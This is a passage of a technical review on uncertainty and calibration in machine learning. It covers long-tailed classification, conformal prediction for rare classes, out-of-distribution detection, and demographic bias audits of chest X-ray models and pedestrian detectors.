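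No type of method did best on all the data. Some forms of stated confidence did better than the alternatives on simulated and real consultations, but on cases from medical exams they did markedly worse than token probabilities and agreement between samples. Ren and colleagues' explanation is that specialized vocabulary distorts token probabilities and the uneven frequency of diagnoses makes agreement less stable. They also point out that a diagnosis can fit everything the patient has said so far and still be premature. For example, a model given stomach pain, nausea and a slight fever may diagnose appendicitis before anyone has asked about diarrhoea.

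The paper's own method, MedConf, looks up the typical symptoms of the proposed diagnosis, has the model check which ones the patient has reported, contradicted or not mentioned, and combines the results into a weighted score. With the language model Llama-3.1 on the simulated consultations, its AUC was 0.129 higher than the average of the 27 other methods. AUC measures ranking, so this result doesn't show that MedConf is better calibrated. The test also included only fairly long consultations and case reports.

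A calibration test also needs an agreed right answer, which medicine doesn't always have. *AI chatbots can identify unnecessary medical tests* (Swan, 2026) describes an Israeli study that measured six AI models' recommendations but not their confidence. The models advised against unnecessary tests and treatments in 94.6% of cases. But for small thyroid nodules found by chance, where medical guidance is disputed, 42.8% of their responses recommended an ultrasound that the study counted as unnecessary. A model that is 80% confident in such a recommendation may or may not be overconfident, depending on which guideline the test treats as correct.

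## Experiments with long-tailed training data

Most datasets contain too few rare cases to study separately, so researchers usually create an imbalance by removing training images from a balanced dataset. They leave the test images unchanged.

### How the benchmarks work

CIFAR-100 has 500 training images and 100 test images in each of its 100 classes. To make the long-tailed version, CIFAR-100-LT, researchers keep all 500 training images of one class, about 4.5% fewer of the next, and so on down to 5 in the last. The imbalance ratio is 500/5, or 100. A class in the middle has about 50 images, and the training set has about 11,000 instead of 50,000. ImageNet-LT is a larger long-tailed dataset, with about 116,000 photographs in 1,000 classes and an imbalance ratio of 256.

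Papers define head and tail classes differently, so their tail results are not directly comparable. The usual rule, given in *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026), is that head classes have more than 100 training images, medium classes 20 to 100, and tail classes fewer than 20. On CIFAR-100-LT, this gives 35 head, 35 medium and 30 tail classes. Li and Zhang divide the classes into equal thirds. In *Conformal Prediction Meets Long-tail Classification*, Liu, Huang and Ong (2025) define the head as the largest classes that together supply 70% of the data, which would be about 26 classes on CIFAR-100-LT.

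The balanced test set has 100 images of even the rarest class, enough to estimate its accuracy to within about 10 percentage points. But balancing also changes the class frequencies, so the rarest third of the classes makes up under 4% of the training images and a third of the test images. The experiment therefore combines a shortage of training examples with a change in class frequencies that Bayes' rule can correct. At a hospital where the rare diseases are as rare as in the training data, only the shortage applies.

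Most of the experiments below use convolutional networks such as ResNet. Corrections that adjust class scores also apply to transformers, but the size of the errors may differ.

### Confidence on common and rare classes

In *Class-Distribution-Aware Calibration for Long-Tailed Visual Recognition*, Islam, Seenivasan and colleagues (2021) trained the same ResNet on two versions of CIFAR-100-LT. At an imbalance ratio of 10, it had an accuracy of 57.6% and an ECE of 0.180. At a ratio of 100, accuracy fell to 38.6% and the ECE rose to 0.328, so its average confidence was probably about 71%. Some of this decline comes from having less data, because the more imbalanced version has only about half as many images.

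*Trustworthy Long-Tailed Classification* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2021) measured calibration separately for head, medium and tail classes. The table shows its results on CIFAR-100-LT for RIDE, an existing method that averages several classifiers, and for its own method, TLC, with four classifiers. The AUC measures how well right answers are separated from wrong ones within each group.

| | Head | Medium | Tail |
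|---|---|---|---|
| RIDE, accuracy | 68.8% | 49.0% | 27.1% |
| RIDE, ECE | 0.145 | 0.238 | 0.343 |
| RIDE, AUC | 0.855 | 0.795 | 0.600 |
| TLC, accuracy | 71.1% | 48.4% | 29.7% |
| TLC, ECE | 0.217 | 0.206 | 0.256 |
| TLC, AUC | 0.853 | 0.777 | 0.586 |

On ImageNet-LT, the tail AUC was below 0.5 for every method tested. Wrong answers about tail images tended to have slightly higher confidence than right ones, so no confidence threshold could have separated the two. A likely reason is that the network usually mistakes a tail image for a head class, to which it assigns a high probability. When it does recognize a tail class, its confidence is low.

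The same mistakes explain why some papers describe these models as overconfident about head classes, while the table shows the largest errors on tail images. When a model confidently places a tail image in a head class, researchers count this as a tail error if they group images by true class, and as a head error if they group them by predicted class, which is the only one of the two that a doctor sees.

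Grouping by true class also makes the problem look worse than it is. Suppose a model gives 100 similar scans a 90% probability of a common disease, and 10 of them turn out to show a rare one. The model is perfectly calibrated on these scans, but on the 10 that show the rare disease, its confidence is 90% and its accuracy is zero. Some of the 0.343 in the table arises this way, and no recalibration could remove it without making other probabilities wrong.

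Using a balanced test set also raises the average calibration error. If the head, medium and tail groups each contain a third of the classes, RIDE's overall ECE of 0.241 would be at most about 0.17 on test images whose class frequencies match the training data.

### Recalibration for unequal classes

Islam and colleagues proposed a version of temperature scaling, CDA-TS, that gives each class its own temperature:

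temperature for class k = T + 0.1 × (images in class k / images in the largest class)

Common classes get a higher temperature, which is meant to lower their scores. At a ratio of 100, T was 2.01, so the temperatures ranged only from 2.02 for the rarest class to 2.11 for the most common.

Chen and Su kept a single temperature but changed how the training images count when choosing it. Their method works as follows:

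1. Describe each class by the average and spread of its images' internal features.
2. For each tail class, mix in a little of the average and spread of the head classes, with more from those that resemble it. "Woman", for example, borrows mostly from "girl" and "boy".
3. Give each tail image in the validation set a weight, which is its probability density under the mixed description divided by its density under the original one. Limit the weights to between 0.3 and 5, and give head images a weight of 1.
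4. Choose the temperature that gives the lowest weighted loss.

Unusual tail images get larger weights, and these are the ones the model is more likely to get wrong. The chosen temperature therefore rises.

| Source and test | Uncorrected ECE | Temperature scaling | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Islam and colleagues, CIFAR-100-LT, ratio 100 | 0.328 | 0.037 | 0.028 |
| Islam and colleagues, Places-LT, ratio 996 | 0.299 | 0.062 | 0.058 |
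| Islam and colleagues, ImageNet-LT | 0.085 | 0.035 | 0.021 |
| Chen and Su, CIFAR-10-LT, ratio 100 | 0.218 | 0.122 | 0.098 |
| Chen and Su, CIFAR-10-LT, ratio 10 | 0.084 | 0.022 | 0.010 |
| Chen and Su, ImageNet-LT | 0.102 | 0.067 | 0.035 |
| Chen and Su, digit model tested on house numbers, ratio 50 | 0.023 | 0.040 | 0.045 |

Ordinary temperature scaling achieved most of the improvement in nearly every row, including 97% of the reduction on CIFAR-100-LT. Chen and Su chose their temperatures on long-tailed validation images, as a hospital would have to, and temperature scaling then left a large error at a ratio of 100. In the last row, both corrections made calibration worse because the house numbers looked different from the handwritten digits in the training data.

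CDA-TS also has a mathematical weakness. Dividing by a higher temperature moves a score towards zero, which lowers a positive score but raises a negative one. A common class with a negative score therefore becomes more likely, which is the opposite of the intended effect. Adding a class-specific constant to each score, the correction given by Bayes' rule for a change in class frequencies, does not have this problem.

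The weakness of Chen and Su's method is that it is sensitive to how much each tail class borrows. In a later test on CIFAR-10-LT, they raised the share from the 0.2% of their main experiments to 0.5%, and the ECE fell from 0.098 to 0.070. With the larger share, borrowing equally from all head classes gave an ECE of 0.081, still better than the main result. The amount of borrowing thus mattered more than the choice of similar classes. A hospital without a balanced test set would have no easy way to find the right amount.

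Temperature scaling remains the baseline for newer methods. *Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026) again finds that imbalance makes calibration much worse, and reports that FeatClip, the closest competitor to its own method on long-tailed data, sometimes lowers accuracy by 4% to 6%. None of these corrections would raise the low tail AUC much, because they mostly preserve the order of the cases.

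### Combining evidence from several classifiers

TLC, the method of Li, Han and colleagues, tries to improve the uncertainty estimate itself. It trains several classifiers, called experts, with the evidential outputs described earlier. Each expert divides a total of 1 between its beliefs in the individual classes and its uncertainty. Li and colleagues combine two experts with Dempster's rule:

combined uncertainty = u₁ × u₂ / (1 − C)

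The conflict, C, is the sum of the products of the experts' beliefs in different classes. If two experts each have an uncertainty of 0.4 and both assign the remaining 0.6 to "tumour", C is 0 and the combined uncertainty is 0.16. If one assigns 0.6 to "tumour" and the other assigns 0.6 to "normal", C is 0.36 and the combined uncertainty is 0.25.

The second result is odd because the experts contradict each other, yet their combined uncertainty is lower than that of either expert alone. Dempster's rule treats the experts as independent sources, but they learn from the same images.

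During training, later experts skip images for which the earlier experts' uncertainty is already low, so they train mainly on harder images, many of them from tail classes. On CIFAR-100-LT (see the table above), the tail ECE fell from 0.343 to 0.256, but the head ECE rose from 0.145 to 0.217 and the tail AUC did not improve. On the easier CIFAR-10-LT, the tail ECE fell from 0.224 to 0.159, and the head ECE rose only from 0.098 to 0.114.

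An evidential network's uncertainty depends heavily on the penalty that limits its evidence, and Li and colleagues' tests support this. When three experts were each trained on every image, adding the penalty raised the AUC for finding errors from 0.637 to 0.762 and hardly changed accuracy.

### A penalty for mistaking a rare class for a common one

Some errors on rare classes matter more than others. A skin cancer mistaken for another rare cancer will probably still get a doctor's attention, while one mistaken for a common mole may not. Li and Zhang add an extra penalty for the second kind of error, as part of a method based on Bayesian decision theory, which chooses the answer with the best expected outcome. They train an ensemble of networks, weighting each image in inverse proportion to the size of its class, and add a term to the loss that pushes the networks apart so that they do not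 all learn the same solution.

To measure the effect, they define a false head rate:

false head rate = tail images placed in head classes / (tail images placed in head classes + tail images placed in tail classes)

When the rarer half of the CIFAR-100-LT classes was treated as the tail, the rate was 73% for an ordinary network, 40% for RIDE, 41% for TLC and 31% for their method. The penalty alone lowered the rate from 39% to 31%, while accuracy fell only from 49.91% to 49.89%. The penalty mainly affects images on which the model is unsure, and switching those predictions to a tail class loses few correct answers.

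However, the false head rate leaves out errors where the model puts a tail image in the wrong tail class or a head image in any tail class. A model that assigned every image to some tail class would have a perfect rate of zero. A clinic using this rate would also need to report false alarms.

Li and Zhang also tested which parts of their method matter. Weighting images by class size raised accuracy from 43.3% to 50.2%, while weaker weights, based on the square root or logarithm of the class size, gave 47.0% and 45.3%. The term that makes the ensemble more diverse by pushing its networks apart added only 0.1 points of accuracy, but it improved the uncertainty estimates, lowering the ECE from 0.134 to 0.104 and raising the AUC from 0.759 to 0.812.

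### Using uncertainty to train and to choose new labels

Uncertainty can also guide training directly. Khan and colleagues found that predictions varied more between runs with dropout for rare classes and difficult images. In 2019 they proposed a loss function that enforces a wider margin around uncertain classes, so that the boundary between a rare class and a common one lies further from the few rare examples.

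The main alternative sets the margin from class sizes alone. Logit adjustment adds the logarithm of each class's frequency to its score during training and leaves it out afterwards. With 500 images in one class and 5 in another, it adds log(100), or about 4.6, more to the common class's score, so the network has to learn a higher score for the rare class to compensate. Balanced Softmax does the same with the number of images instead of the frequency.

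*Structured Proper Loss Geometries for Multiclass Classification* (2026) compares loss functions under the same conditions at an imbalance ratio of 30. Balanced Softmax and logit adjustment reached 63% accuracy on balanced test data, while an ordinary loss and three new losses that do not correct for class frequency reached only about 16%. The paper warns that a low ECE means little when accuracy is so poor.

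This comparison does not include uncertainty weights, and neither do Li and Zhang's tests of different weights, so they do not show whether weighting by uncertainty works better than weighting by class size. TLC was 1.5 points more accurate than RIDE on CIFAR-100-LT, but the two differ in several ways, so the gain may not come from uncertainty weights. A fair test would train the same network with each kind of weight, and then with both, because rare classes are also the uncertain ones and uncertainty weights may help only by tracking class size. Uncertainty weights could also do harm when an image is uncertain because it is blurred or mislabeled, since training would then emphasize images from which the network can learn little. Until someone shows that they have a clear advantage, logit adjustment is the more sensible default, as it needs only the class counts.

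Uncertainty scores can also help choose which cases to label next. If a rare disease were ten times as common as usual among the scans a score selected, a hospital would need to label only a tenth as many scans to find the same number of cases. But the score has to be high for the cases the model misclassifies, and on ImageNet-LT the model was at least as confident on the misclassified tail images as on the others. If a model confidently mistakes a rare disease for a common one, its uncertainty score will not select those scans for labelling.

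Scans chosen this way are useful for training, but they are also harder than typical cases of the disease, so conformal thresholds computed from them would be too loose. When people choose labels from a model's suggestions, as on plant identification apps, a class that the model rarely suggests may get few new labels. Ding and colleagues warn in their 2025 work on long-tailed data that the range of classes a model recognizes can then shrink with each round of training.

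### Prediction sets for rare classes

Ding and colleagues proposed including rare classes in the prediction sets more often. They tested this on Pl@ntNet-300K, a collection of photographs of 1,081 plant species, with a target of 90% coverage.

| Method | Average species per set | Species with coverage of 50% or less |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold for all species | 1.57 | 421 |
| A separate threshold for each species | 780 | 0 |
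| One threshold, adjusted for frequency | 2.57 | 180 |

The standard method gives short lists but usually leaves out the right answer for more than a third of the species. Using a separate threshold for each species fixes this by making the lists include most of the species, because any species with too few calibration photographs is added to every list.

The third method divides each species' probability by its share of the training photographs before applying the threshold. Suppose the model assigns a photograph a 60% probability for a species that makes up 5% of the training photographs, and 2% for one that makes up 0.01%. The ratios are 12 and 200, so the method adds the rarer species to the set first. Ding and colleagues prove that, if the probabilities are correct, this ratio gives the highest average coverage across species for any given set size. The method keeps the overall 90% guarantee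 but doesn't guarantee coverage for any individual species.

Another method uses a weighted average of the common threshold and the separate ones. With a weight of 99% on the separate thresholds, the average set size fell from 780 species to 7.6. The model gives rare species probabilities close to zero, so even a slightly stricter threshold excludes most of them. The guaranteed coverage falls to 80%, although the actual coverage in these experiments stayed close to 90%.

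Liu, Huang and Ong instead penalize head classes that are far down the model's ranking for an image. Keeping 90% coverage overall then requires a looser threshold, which lets in more tail classes. In one test on ImageNet-LT, this reduced the difference in coverage between head and tail from 2.2 to 1.1 percentage points, with slightly smaller sets. A second version, which scales the penalty with class frequency, reduced the typical coverage error of individual classes from 19.0 to 15.9 points. These errors were far larger than the difference between head and tail, which averages over hundreds of classes.

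Liu and colleagues tested on long-tailed data with 1,000 classes and either 2,453 or 8,442 test images, an average of about two or eight per class. If a class has a true coverage of 90% and only three test images, there is a 27% chance that at least one image is not covered, which would put the class's measured coverage at 67% or lower.

Octadion and colleagues investigated how many test images such comparisons need. They gave a hypothetical method the test labels to set the best possible threshold for every class, then reduced the number of test images. Below about 35 images per class, even this method showed no improvement in the coverage of the worst class. In Pl@ntNet-300K, 83% of species have fewer than 30 test images, as do 97% of the 8,142 species in iNaturalist-2018. Earlier findings that two methods cover the worst class equally well on these datasets may therefore be due to the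 lack of test images. Averages over many species, like those in the table, are more reliable. Ding and colleagues got similar averages on a reduced dataset with 100 test images per species.

Octadion and colleagues designed their own method for classes with no calibration cases. It uses the classifier's weights, which show how closely a class resembles its neighbours, to predict how much looser each class's threshold should be. It applies only about a tenth of the predicted change, because one bad prediction can ruin a class's coverage. On 300 ImageNet classes whose calibration images they had removed, the method raised coverage of the worst class by 5.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 11.0). The best of eight existing methods gained 1.6 points, which was not statistically significant, and Ding and colleagues' averaged thresholds gained nothing.

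However, the classifier had trained on plenty of images of each of these classes, so they were not really rare. When Octadion and colleagues altered the weights to resemble those of rare plant species, the gain became a loss of 1.4 points.

*Class Adaptive Conformal Training* (2026) instead changes the network's training, adding a penalty for each class that depends on how far that class's coverage is from the target. It reports smaller prediction sets at an imbalance ratio of 10. But it used balanced calibration data, which a hospital with few cases of a disease would not have.

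### Telling a rare class from a new one

A model can fail to distinguish photographs of a rare species from those of a species missing from its training data. Software that rejects unfamiliar images may therefore reject the rare cases most needed for training. Models also make the opposite error and assign a new kind of object to a head class, which is one with many training examples.

Feng, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection with Refined Separate Class Learning*, address both errors. They add an "outlier" class to the network and train it on unrelated images. They choose some outliers that resemble head classes and some that resemble tail classes, so that the network learns to separate outliers from both. In testing, they set the threshold to catch 95% of new images and measured how many known images the network also flagged.

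| Training data | Known images flagged, softmax confidence | Known images flagged, new method |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-LT | 75% | 28% |
| CIFAR-100-LT | 83% | 63% |
| ImageNet-LT | 90% | 73% |

The new method was the best of those compared on each dataset, but with 100 or more classes it still flagged most images of known classes. If one image in 100 showed something new, a clinic that processed 1,000 images would get about 630 flags at the CIFAR-100-LT rates, of which 9 or 10 would be for new objects.

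Feng and colleagues report accuracy separately for head and tail classes, but their main results give only one flag rate for all known images. If 40% of the images were from tail classes, a rate of 63% could mean that the method flagged 90% of tail images and 45% of head images, or 63% of each. The first case would be a serious problem for a system that discards flagged images. If a doctor reviews every flagged image, mistaking a rare class for a new one only takes extra time, and the doctor's label could help the model learn either kind of class.

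TLC's evidence-based uncertainty also did little to separate known images from new ones. When TLC was trained on CIFAR-100-LT, its AUC for detecting new images was between 0.53 and 0.57, depending on the number of experts and the source of the images. In *Exploiting Inter-Sample Information for Long-tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Udayangani, Dolatabadi and colleagues (2025) use relations between images instead of judging each image alone. They also aim to improve on the poor tail accuracy of earlier detectors.

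In *MARVEL*, Anudeep and Sundaresan (2026) built a medical benchmark from retinal photographs, skin images and slides of bowel tissue, each with an imbalance ratio of 50. They withheld some classes from training to serve as new diseases or tissues. For the retinal data, they trained the network on 846 images of 16 eye conditions, then tested it on 24 other conditions. The benchmark also includes corrupted images, images from different equipment or body parts, and everyday photographs.

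MARVEL trains three classifiers with different margins, one with no adjustment for class size, one with the adjustment used in logit adjustment, and one with twice that adjustment. A separate outlier detector learns to distinguish medical images from ImageNet photographs. Compared with earlier methods, MARVEL reduced the average rate of missed new images by 8% on the retinal data, 13% on the skin data and 37% on the tissue slides. These averages do not show how well it recognizes new diseases in particular, which matters because a detector trained on everyday photographs might mainly learn to recognize such photographs.

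Anudeep and Sundaresan set the threshold the opposite way from Feng and colleagues. They accept 95% of known images and count how many new ones are also accepted, so the two sets of results are not comparable. This suits a clinic with limited time for reviews, since only 5% of known cases are flagged. But if the tail classes make up less than 5% of a hospital's patients, a detector could flag every patient in those classes and still meet the target. Only a separate flag rate for each class, or at least for the tail, would reveal this.

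## Studies of biased data and patient or road-user groups

Overall results can hide errors in groups of people, such as women or children, just as they hide errors in rare classes, but the causes of group errors are harder to find. Under-representation, wrong labels and irrelevant cues can all raise a group's error rate, but they affect uncertainty estimates differently. A model may be uncertain about a patient if it has seen few similar ones, and more data would help. Uncertainty estimates do not reflect consistently wrong labels, and an irrelevant cue often makes the model more confident.

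### Chest X-ray audits and the dispute over their meaning

Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, trained a convolutional network on three public X-ray collections, separately and combined, with a total of 707,626 images. They measured how often it labelled an ill patient "no finding". In the collection from a Boston hospital, this happened more often to women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes. The same groups had fewer false alarms, so the network was biased towards calling them healthy rather than making more errors of both kinds.

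Under-representation can't explain all of this, since 48% of the Boston images came from women. The review *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography* describes a later test by Glocker and colleagues on the Stanford collection, CheXpert. They scored models by the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. For women, the score for recognizing "no finding" was about 7% below the group average, and for Black patients, the score for detecting fluid around the lungs was about 11% below average.

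Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, tested a model trained on X-rays and their written reports, without separate disease labels. On 666 Stanford images, the model was about as accurate as three radiologists, but its miss rates differed more between groups than theirs did. If those images have the same racial mix as the full collection, only about 36 show Black patients. In a larger Spanish collection, which gave firmer evidence on age, the miss rates for patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80 differed by more than 20 percentage points for 45 of 48 findings.

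Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, objected that the 2021 audit could not identify the cause of the gaps. In the Stanford collection, "no finding" applies to 7% of white women over 40 but 21% of Black women under 40. Suppose an X-ray shows features that are six times as common in healthy people as in ill ones. By Bayes' rule, the chance of "no finding" is 31% for a woman in the first group and 61% for a woman in the second. With a threshold of 50%, a perfectly calibrated model would label only the second woman's X-ray "no finding". A single threshold therefore produces unequal error rates even without a fault in the model.

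In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) tested 117 chest X-ray models on the Boston and Stanford data. Each model was a simple classifier for one of 13 findings, attached to one of nine pretrained networks, most of them vision transformers. Within each hospital, none of the models ranked images significantly worse for one racial group than for another. But when all groups shared the same threshold, the highest and lowest false-positive rates among them differed by a median of 12 percentage points in Boston and 6 at Stanford.

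Fewer false alarms usually came with more missed findings. Among Boston patients under 40, the typical model detected 50% of findings in Hispanic patients and 70% in white patients, with false-alarm rates of 13% and 28%, respectively. Pretraining on equal numbers of images from each racial group did not reduce the gap in false alarms, although the final classifiers were still trained on unbalanced data.

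This result supports Bernhardt and colleagues' explanation, but it doesn't prove that the models rank patients equally well in every group. In the Boston data, the test could typically detect only AUC differences above about 0.08, and the median observed difference was 0.06. For age groups, more than half of the models showed a significant difference in ranking. Lotfinia and colleagues also show how easily an audit can mislead. When they pooled patients from all hospitals, 40 models seemed to rank patients better in some racial groups than in others. When they assigned race at random and treated several X-rays of one patient as independent, about half of the tests falsely found a significant difference.

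A hospital could set a separate threshold for each group. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues object that this requires knowing each patient's group, that people describe their own race inconsistently, and that small groups give unreliable thresholds. Four racial groups, two sexes, four age bands and three types of insurance would require 96 thresholds, one for each combination. The right remedy also depends on calibration. If scores differ only because disease rates do, equalizing the error rates means treating patients with the same risk differently, the conflict Kleinberg and colleagues described. If the model's risk estimates are wrong for one group, the hospital should recalibrate it for that group. *On the Role of Calibration in Benchmarking Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) notes that a skin cancer model's AUC doesn't show whether the model overestimates or underestimates a group's risk.

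### Which pedestrians detectors miss

The largest measured gap in driving is between children and adults. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested eight pedestrian detectors on 8,311 street images labelled for apparent age and gender and, in one dataset, skin tone. The miss rate was on average 20.14 percentage points higher for children than for adults. The gap was 1.19 points between men and women and 0.44 between people with darker and lighter skin. At night, however, the detectors missed significantly more women than men. Under some conditions, such as brighter images, detection improved and the gaps narrowed.

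The skin-tone result is disputed. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025), an audit of how pose and partly hidden bodies affect detection, cites earlier evidence that detectors miss people with darker skin more often. Li and colleagues note that an earlier skin-tone study used only one dataset and two general-purpose object detectors. Their own skin-tone comparison also uses a single dataset, because their images from European cities showed too few people with darker skin. The comparison has 3,513 skin-tone labels, while the one for age has 20,115 labels.

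They also included only pedestrians who were at least 50 pixels tall and hardly hidden, so the gaps could be different for people further away. Children are smaller than adults, which may explain part of the age gap. Comparing pedestrians of equal height in the image, as *Beyond Overall Accuracy* does for its own groups, helps separate size from other causes. If a child is hard to see because of her height, she is in just as much danger, but the remedy might be a sharper camera instead of more pictures of children.

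Uncertainty estimates can also fail to flag pedestrians that a detector misses. The detector gives a confidence score to each box it draws around a person, so a child with no box has no score. Lowering the confidence threshold recovers the child only if the detector had produced a low-confidence box, and it also adds false alarms. If there was no such box, the warning has to come from another sensor or from an uncertainty score for every part of the image.

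### Uncertainty scores compared across groups

Most audits compare the accuracy of a model's answers, but a few recent ones examine its uncertainty scores. *SpatialUQ* (2026) tested how well a score based on spatial consistency detects a model's errors on 25,596 chest X-rays. For one network, the AUC was 0.784 for both women and men, but it fell from 0.820 for patients under 40 to 0.751 for those aged 60 to 80. For a different network, the AUC rose from 0.772 to 0.794 across the same age groups. If a hospital changes its model, the uncertainty score may therefore be weakest for different patients than before.

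*Calibrated Alzheimer's Conversion Risk in Mild Cognitive Impairment* (2026) compared calibration slopes, which are 1 for a calibrated model and above 1 when its probabilities are too cautious. The slopes ranged from 1.14 for Black patients to 1.31 for women. Conformal sets had nearly the same average size for men (1.41) and women (1.37). The racial groups were too small to rule out moderate differences. Coverage was at least 92% at nine of the ten largest outside clinics and 77% at the tenth, which had only 13 patients and 3 misses.

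### When the labels measure the wrong thing

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a commercial program that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. Programs of this type affected millions of people. This one predicted each patient's future health costs and treated high costs as a sign of great need. But the health system spends less on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs, partly because Black patients have less access to care. As a result, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score, with more signs of uncontrolled illness. Removing the disparity would have raised Black patients' share of the extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

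The program predicted costs well, so no test against cost records would have revealed the problem. Suppose two equally ill patients will cost $10,000 and $7,000, and a model predicts both figures exactly. If the clinic offers help to patients whose predicted cost is above $8,000, only the first patient gets it. These predictions contain no error to detect, and an ensemble trained on the same records would produce similar ones. A clinic can find this bias only by comparing the scores with a direct measure of health, as Obermeyer and colleagues did.

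Wrong diagnoses cause a similar problem in the X-ray audits. A model that repeats the doctors' mistakes scores well against their records, while a better model that finds the patients they missed appears to raise false alarms. Bernhardt and colleagues conclude that an audit can't measure underdiagnosis if its test labels have the same bias as the training labels. They consider relabelling the images the most effective remedy, and perhaps the only one. Adjusting thresholds doesn't solve the problem, because similar images have different labels in different groups.

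The labels in the Stanford collection add further noise because software extracted them from radiologists' reports. Measured against radiologists' own labels, the software's F1 score (which combines missed and false labels, with 1 as perfect) was only 0.76 for "no finding". Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues acknowledge that the labels may contain doctors' biases and warn that nobody had checked whether such software works equally well for all groups. Their audit is good evidence that the models' outputs differ between groups, but weaker evidence of how many ill patients in each group the models would miss.

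### Why shortcuts produce confident errors

Doctors often treat pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) with a chest tube, so a model trained on hospital X-rays can learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid. Such a model tends to miss patients who have fluid but no tube, and these patients may be untreated and undiagnosed.

Suppose the model adds up evidence in log-odds, where 0 means a 50% chance of fluid. The shadow in the lung adds 2 and the missing tube subtracts 4, for a total of −2, so the model is 88% confident that there is no fluid. Counting a missing tube as evidence against fluid was sensible during training, since most patients without a tube had no fluid, and the model may even be well calibrated across all patients without a tube. Networks trained on the same images tend to learn the same rule, so an ensemble may show little disagreement about patients whose fluid it misses.

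The same can happen with rulers, hairs and reflections in skin photographs. In *Causal Uncertainty-Decomposed Ensemble Learning for Confounding-Aware Skin Cancer Detection in Dermoscopic Images*, Khan and Ahmad (2026) trained a network to separate features of the skin lesion from features of the photograph, then combined three classifiers using one or both sets of features. When they added artificial hairs, scales and reflections to 500 test images, their ensemble's accuracy, averaged over the classes, fell by 5.0% in relative terms, compared with 9.6% for an ordinary ensemble. On the unaltered test set, its ECE was 0.039, compared with 0.058 for the ordinary ensemble.

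The separation was incomplete, because a classifier could still predict the diagnosis better than chance from the photograph features alone. Khan and Ahmad did not test the method by skin tone, and their dataset mostly shows lighter skin. Their method also took 419 milliseconds per image, almost ten times as long as the ordinary ensemble.

*The Role of Model Confidence on Bias Effects in Measured Uncertainties* (2025) reports that, in models that answer questions about images, removing biases improves estimates of uncertainty, especially epistemic uncertainty. Correcting the text gave most of the benefit, and also correcting the image brought no further gain.

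### How deferral can widen the gap

If a model is confidently wrong about one group, deferring its least confident answers mostly helps other people. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested this on five datasets with known shortcuts, including chest tubes in X-rays. They formed groups from each combination of true label and shortcut, such as "fluid, no tube". As the models answered fewer cases, their average accuracy on the answered cases rose in all five datasets. But the worst group's accuracy fell on a set of celebrity photographs, and on the X-rays it rose slightly at some thresholds and fell at others. On pairs of sentences, lowering the answer rate to 50% raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75%, but the next-worst group's rose from 77% to 95%. Results were similar when confidence was estimated with Monte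 Carlo dropout.

Whether a group benefits depends on the distribution of its margins. For a model with two classes, Jones and colleagues convert the probability p of the chosen answer into a confidence of ½ log(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 at 50% and 1 at 88%. The margin is this confidence if the answer is right and minus the confidence if it is wrong. With a threshold of τ, the model abstains on margins between −τ and τ, so

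accuracy on answered cases = share above τ / (share above τ + share below −τ)

Suppose, for example, that the margins in three groups follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1 but different averages, and that the model answers only when it is at least 88% confident.

| Average margin | Accuracy on all cases | Accuracy on answered cases | Answer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.1% | 95.6% | 52.3% |
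| 0.25 | 59.9% | 68.2% | 33.2% |
| −0.5 | 30.9% | 17.8% | 37.5% |

Abstaining makes the model less accurate for the group in the last row. Accuracy improves in the other two groups, but the gap between them grows from 24 to 27 points. Jones and colleagues proved a general version of this result for symmetric margin distributions that are "left-log-concave", meaning that the logarithm of the share of cases below a given margin is a concave function up to the mean. Normal distributions and symmetric mixtures of two normal distributions have this property. If a group's margins follow such a distribution, raising the threshold improves accuracy when the model starts out at least 50% accurate for that group, and reduces it otherwise.

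They also asked when a group at least keeps pace with the others. Their comparison is a system that gives the same total numbers of right and wrong answers but abstains without regard to group. If every group starts above 50% accuracy, the worst group can match this comparison at every threshold only if

borderline cases in other groups / borderline cases in the worst group ≤ error rate of other groups / error rate of the worst group

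Borderline cases are those with a margin near zero. In the first two rows of the table, the error rates are 15.9% and 40.1%, so the second group would need a share of borderline cases at least 2.5 times as large as the first group's. Its share is only 1.6 times as large, so it falls behind. The higher a group's initial error rate, the harder this condition is to meet.

Part of the effect comes from grouping patients by their true diagnosis. As with rare classes, this can make even a calibrated model look confidently wrong about uncommon cases. But a better model could still use the shadow in the lung to recognize patients with fluid and no tube.

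Jones and colleagues obtained better results by reducing the accuracy gaps between groups before letting the models abstain. They used group distributionally robust optimization, which trains a model to minimize the loss of the worst-performing group. Accuracy then became more similar across groups, and abstaining improved the worst group's accuracy on every dataset. The method requires group labels during training, so developers must already know which features define the groups, such as the presence of a chest tube.

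Deferral sometimes works on difficult cases. When Khan and Ahmad deferred the most uncertain 10% of skin images, the share of melanomas missed among the remaining images fell from 13.8% to 9.2%, though some confident errors remained. Neither study measured what happens to deferred patients. A group that gets poor automatic answers might still do well if most of its cases reach a good doctor.

### Conformal sets and unequal decisions

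Instead of abstaining, a system can give a person a conformal set of possible answers. Researchers have widely treated equal coverage in every group as the fair standard for such sets. Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, tested that view in experiments with 600 paid volunteers. The tasks were to recognize a person's occupation from a photograph shown for one second, an occupation from a written biography, and an emotion from a voice recording. Each volunteer answered 50 questions, either without help or with one of three kinds of set:

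- standard conformal sets, with one threshold for everyone
- group-specific sets, with a separate threshold for each age group or gender
- average-size sets, which aim for the fewest errors at a given average size

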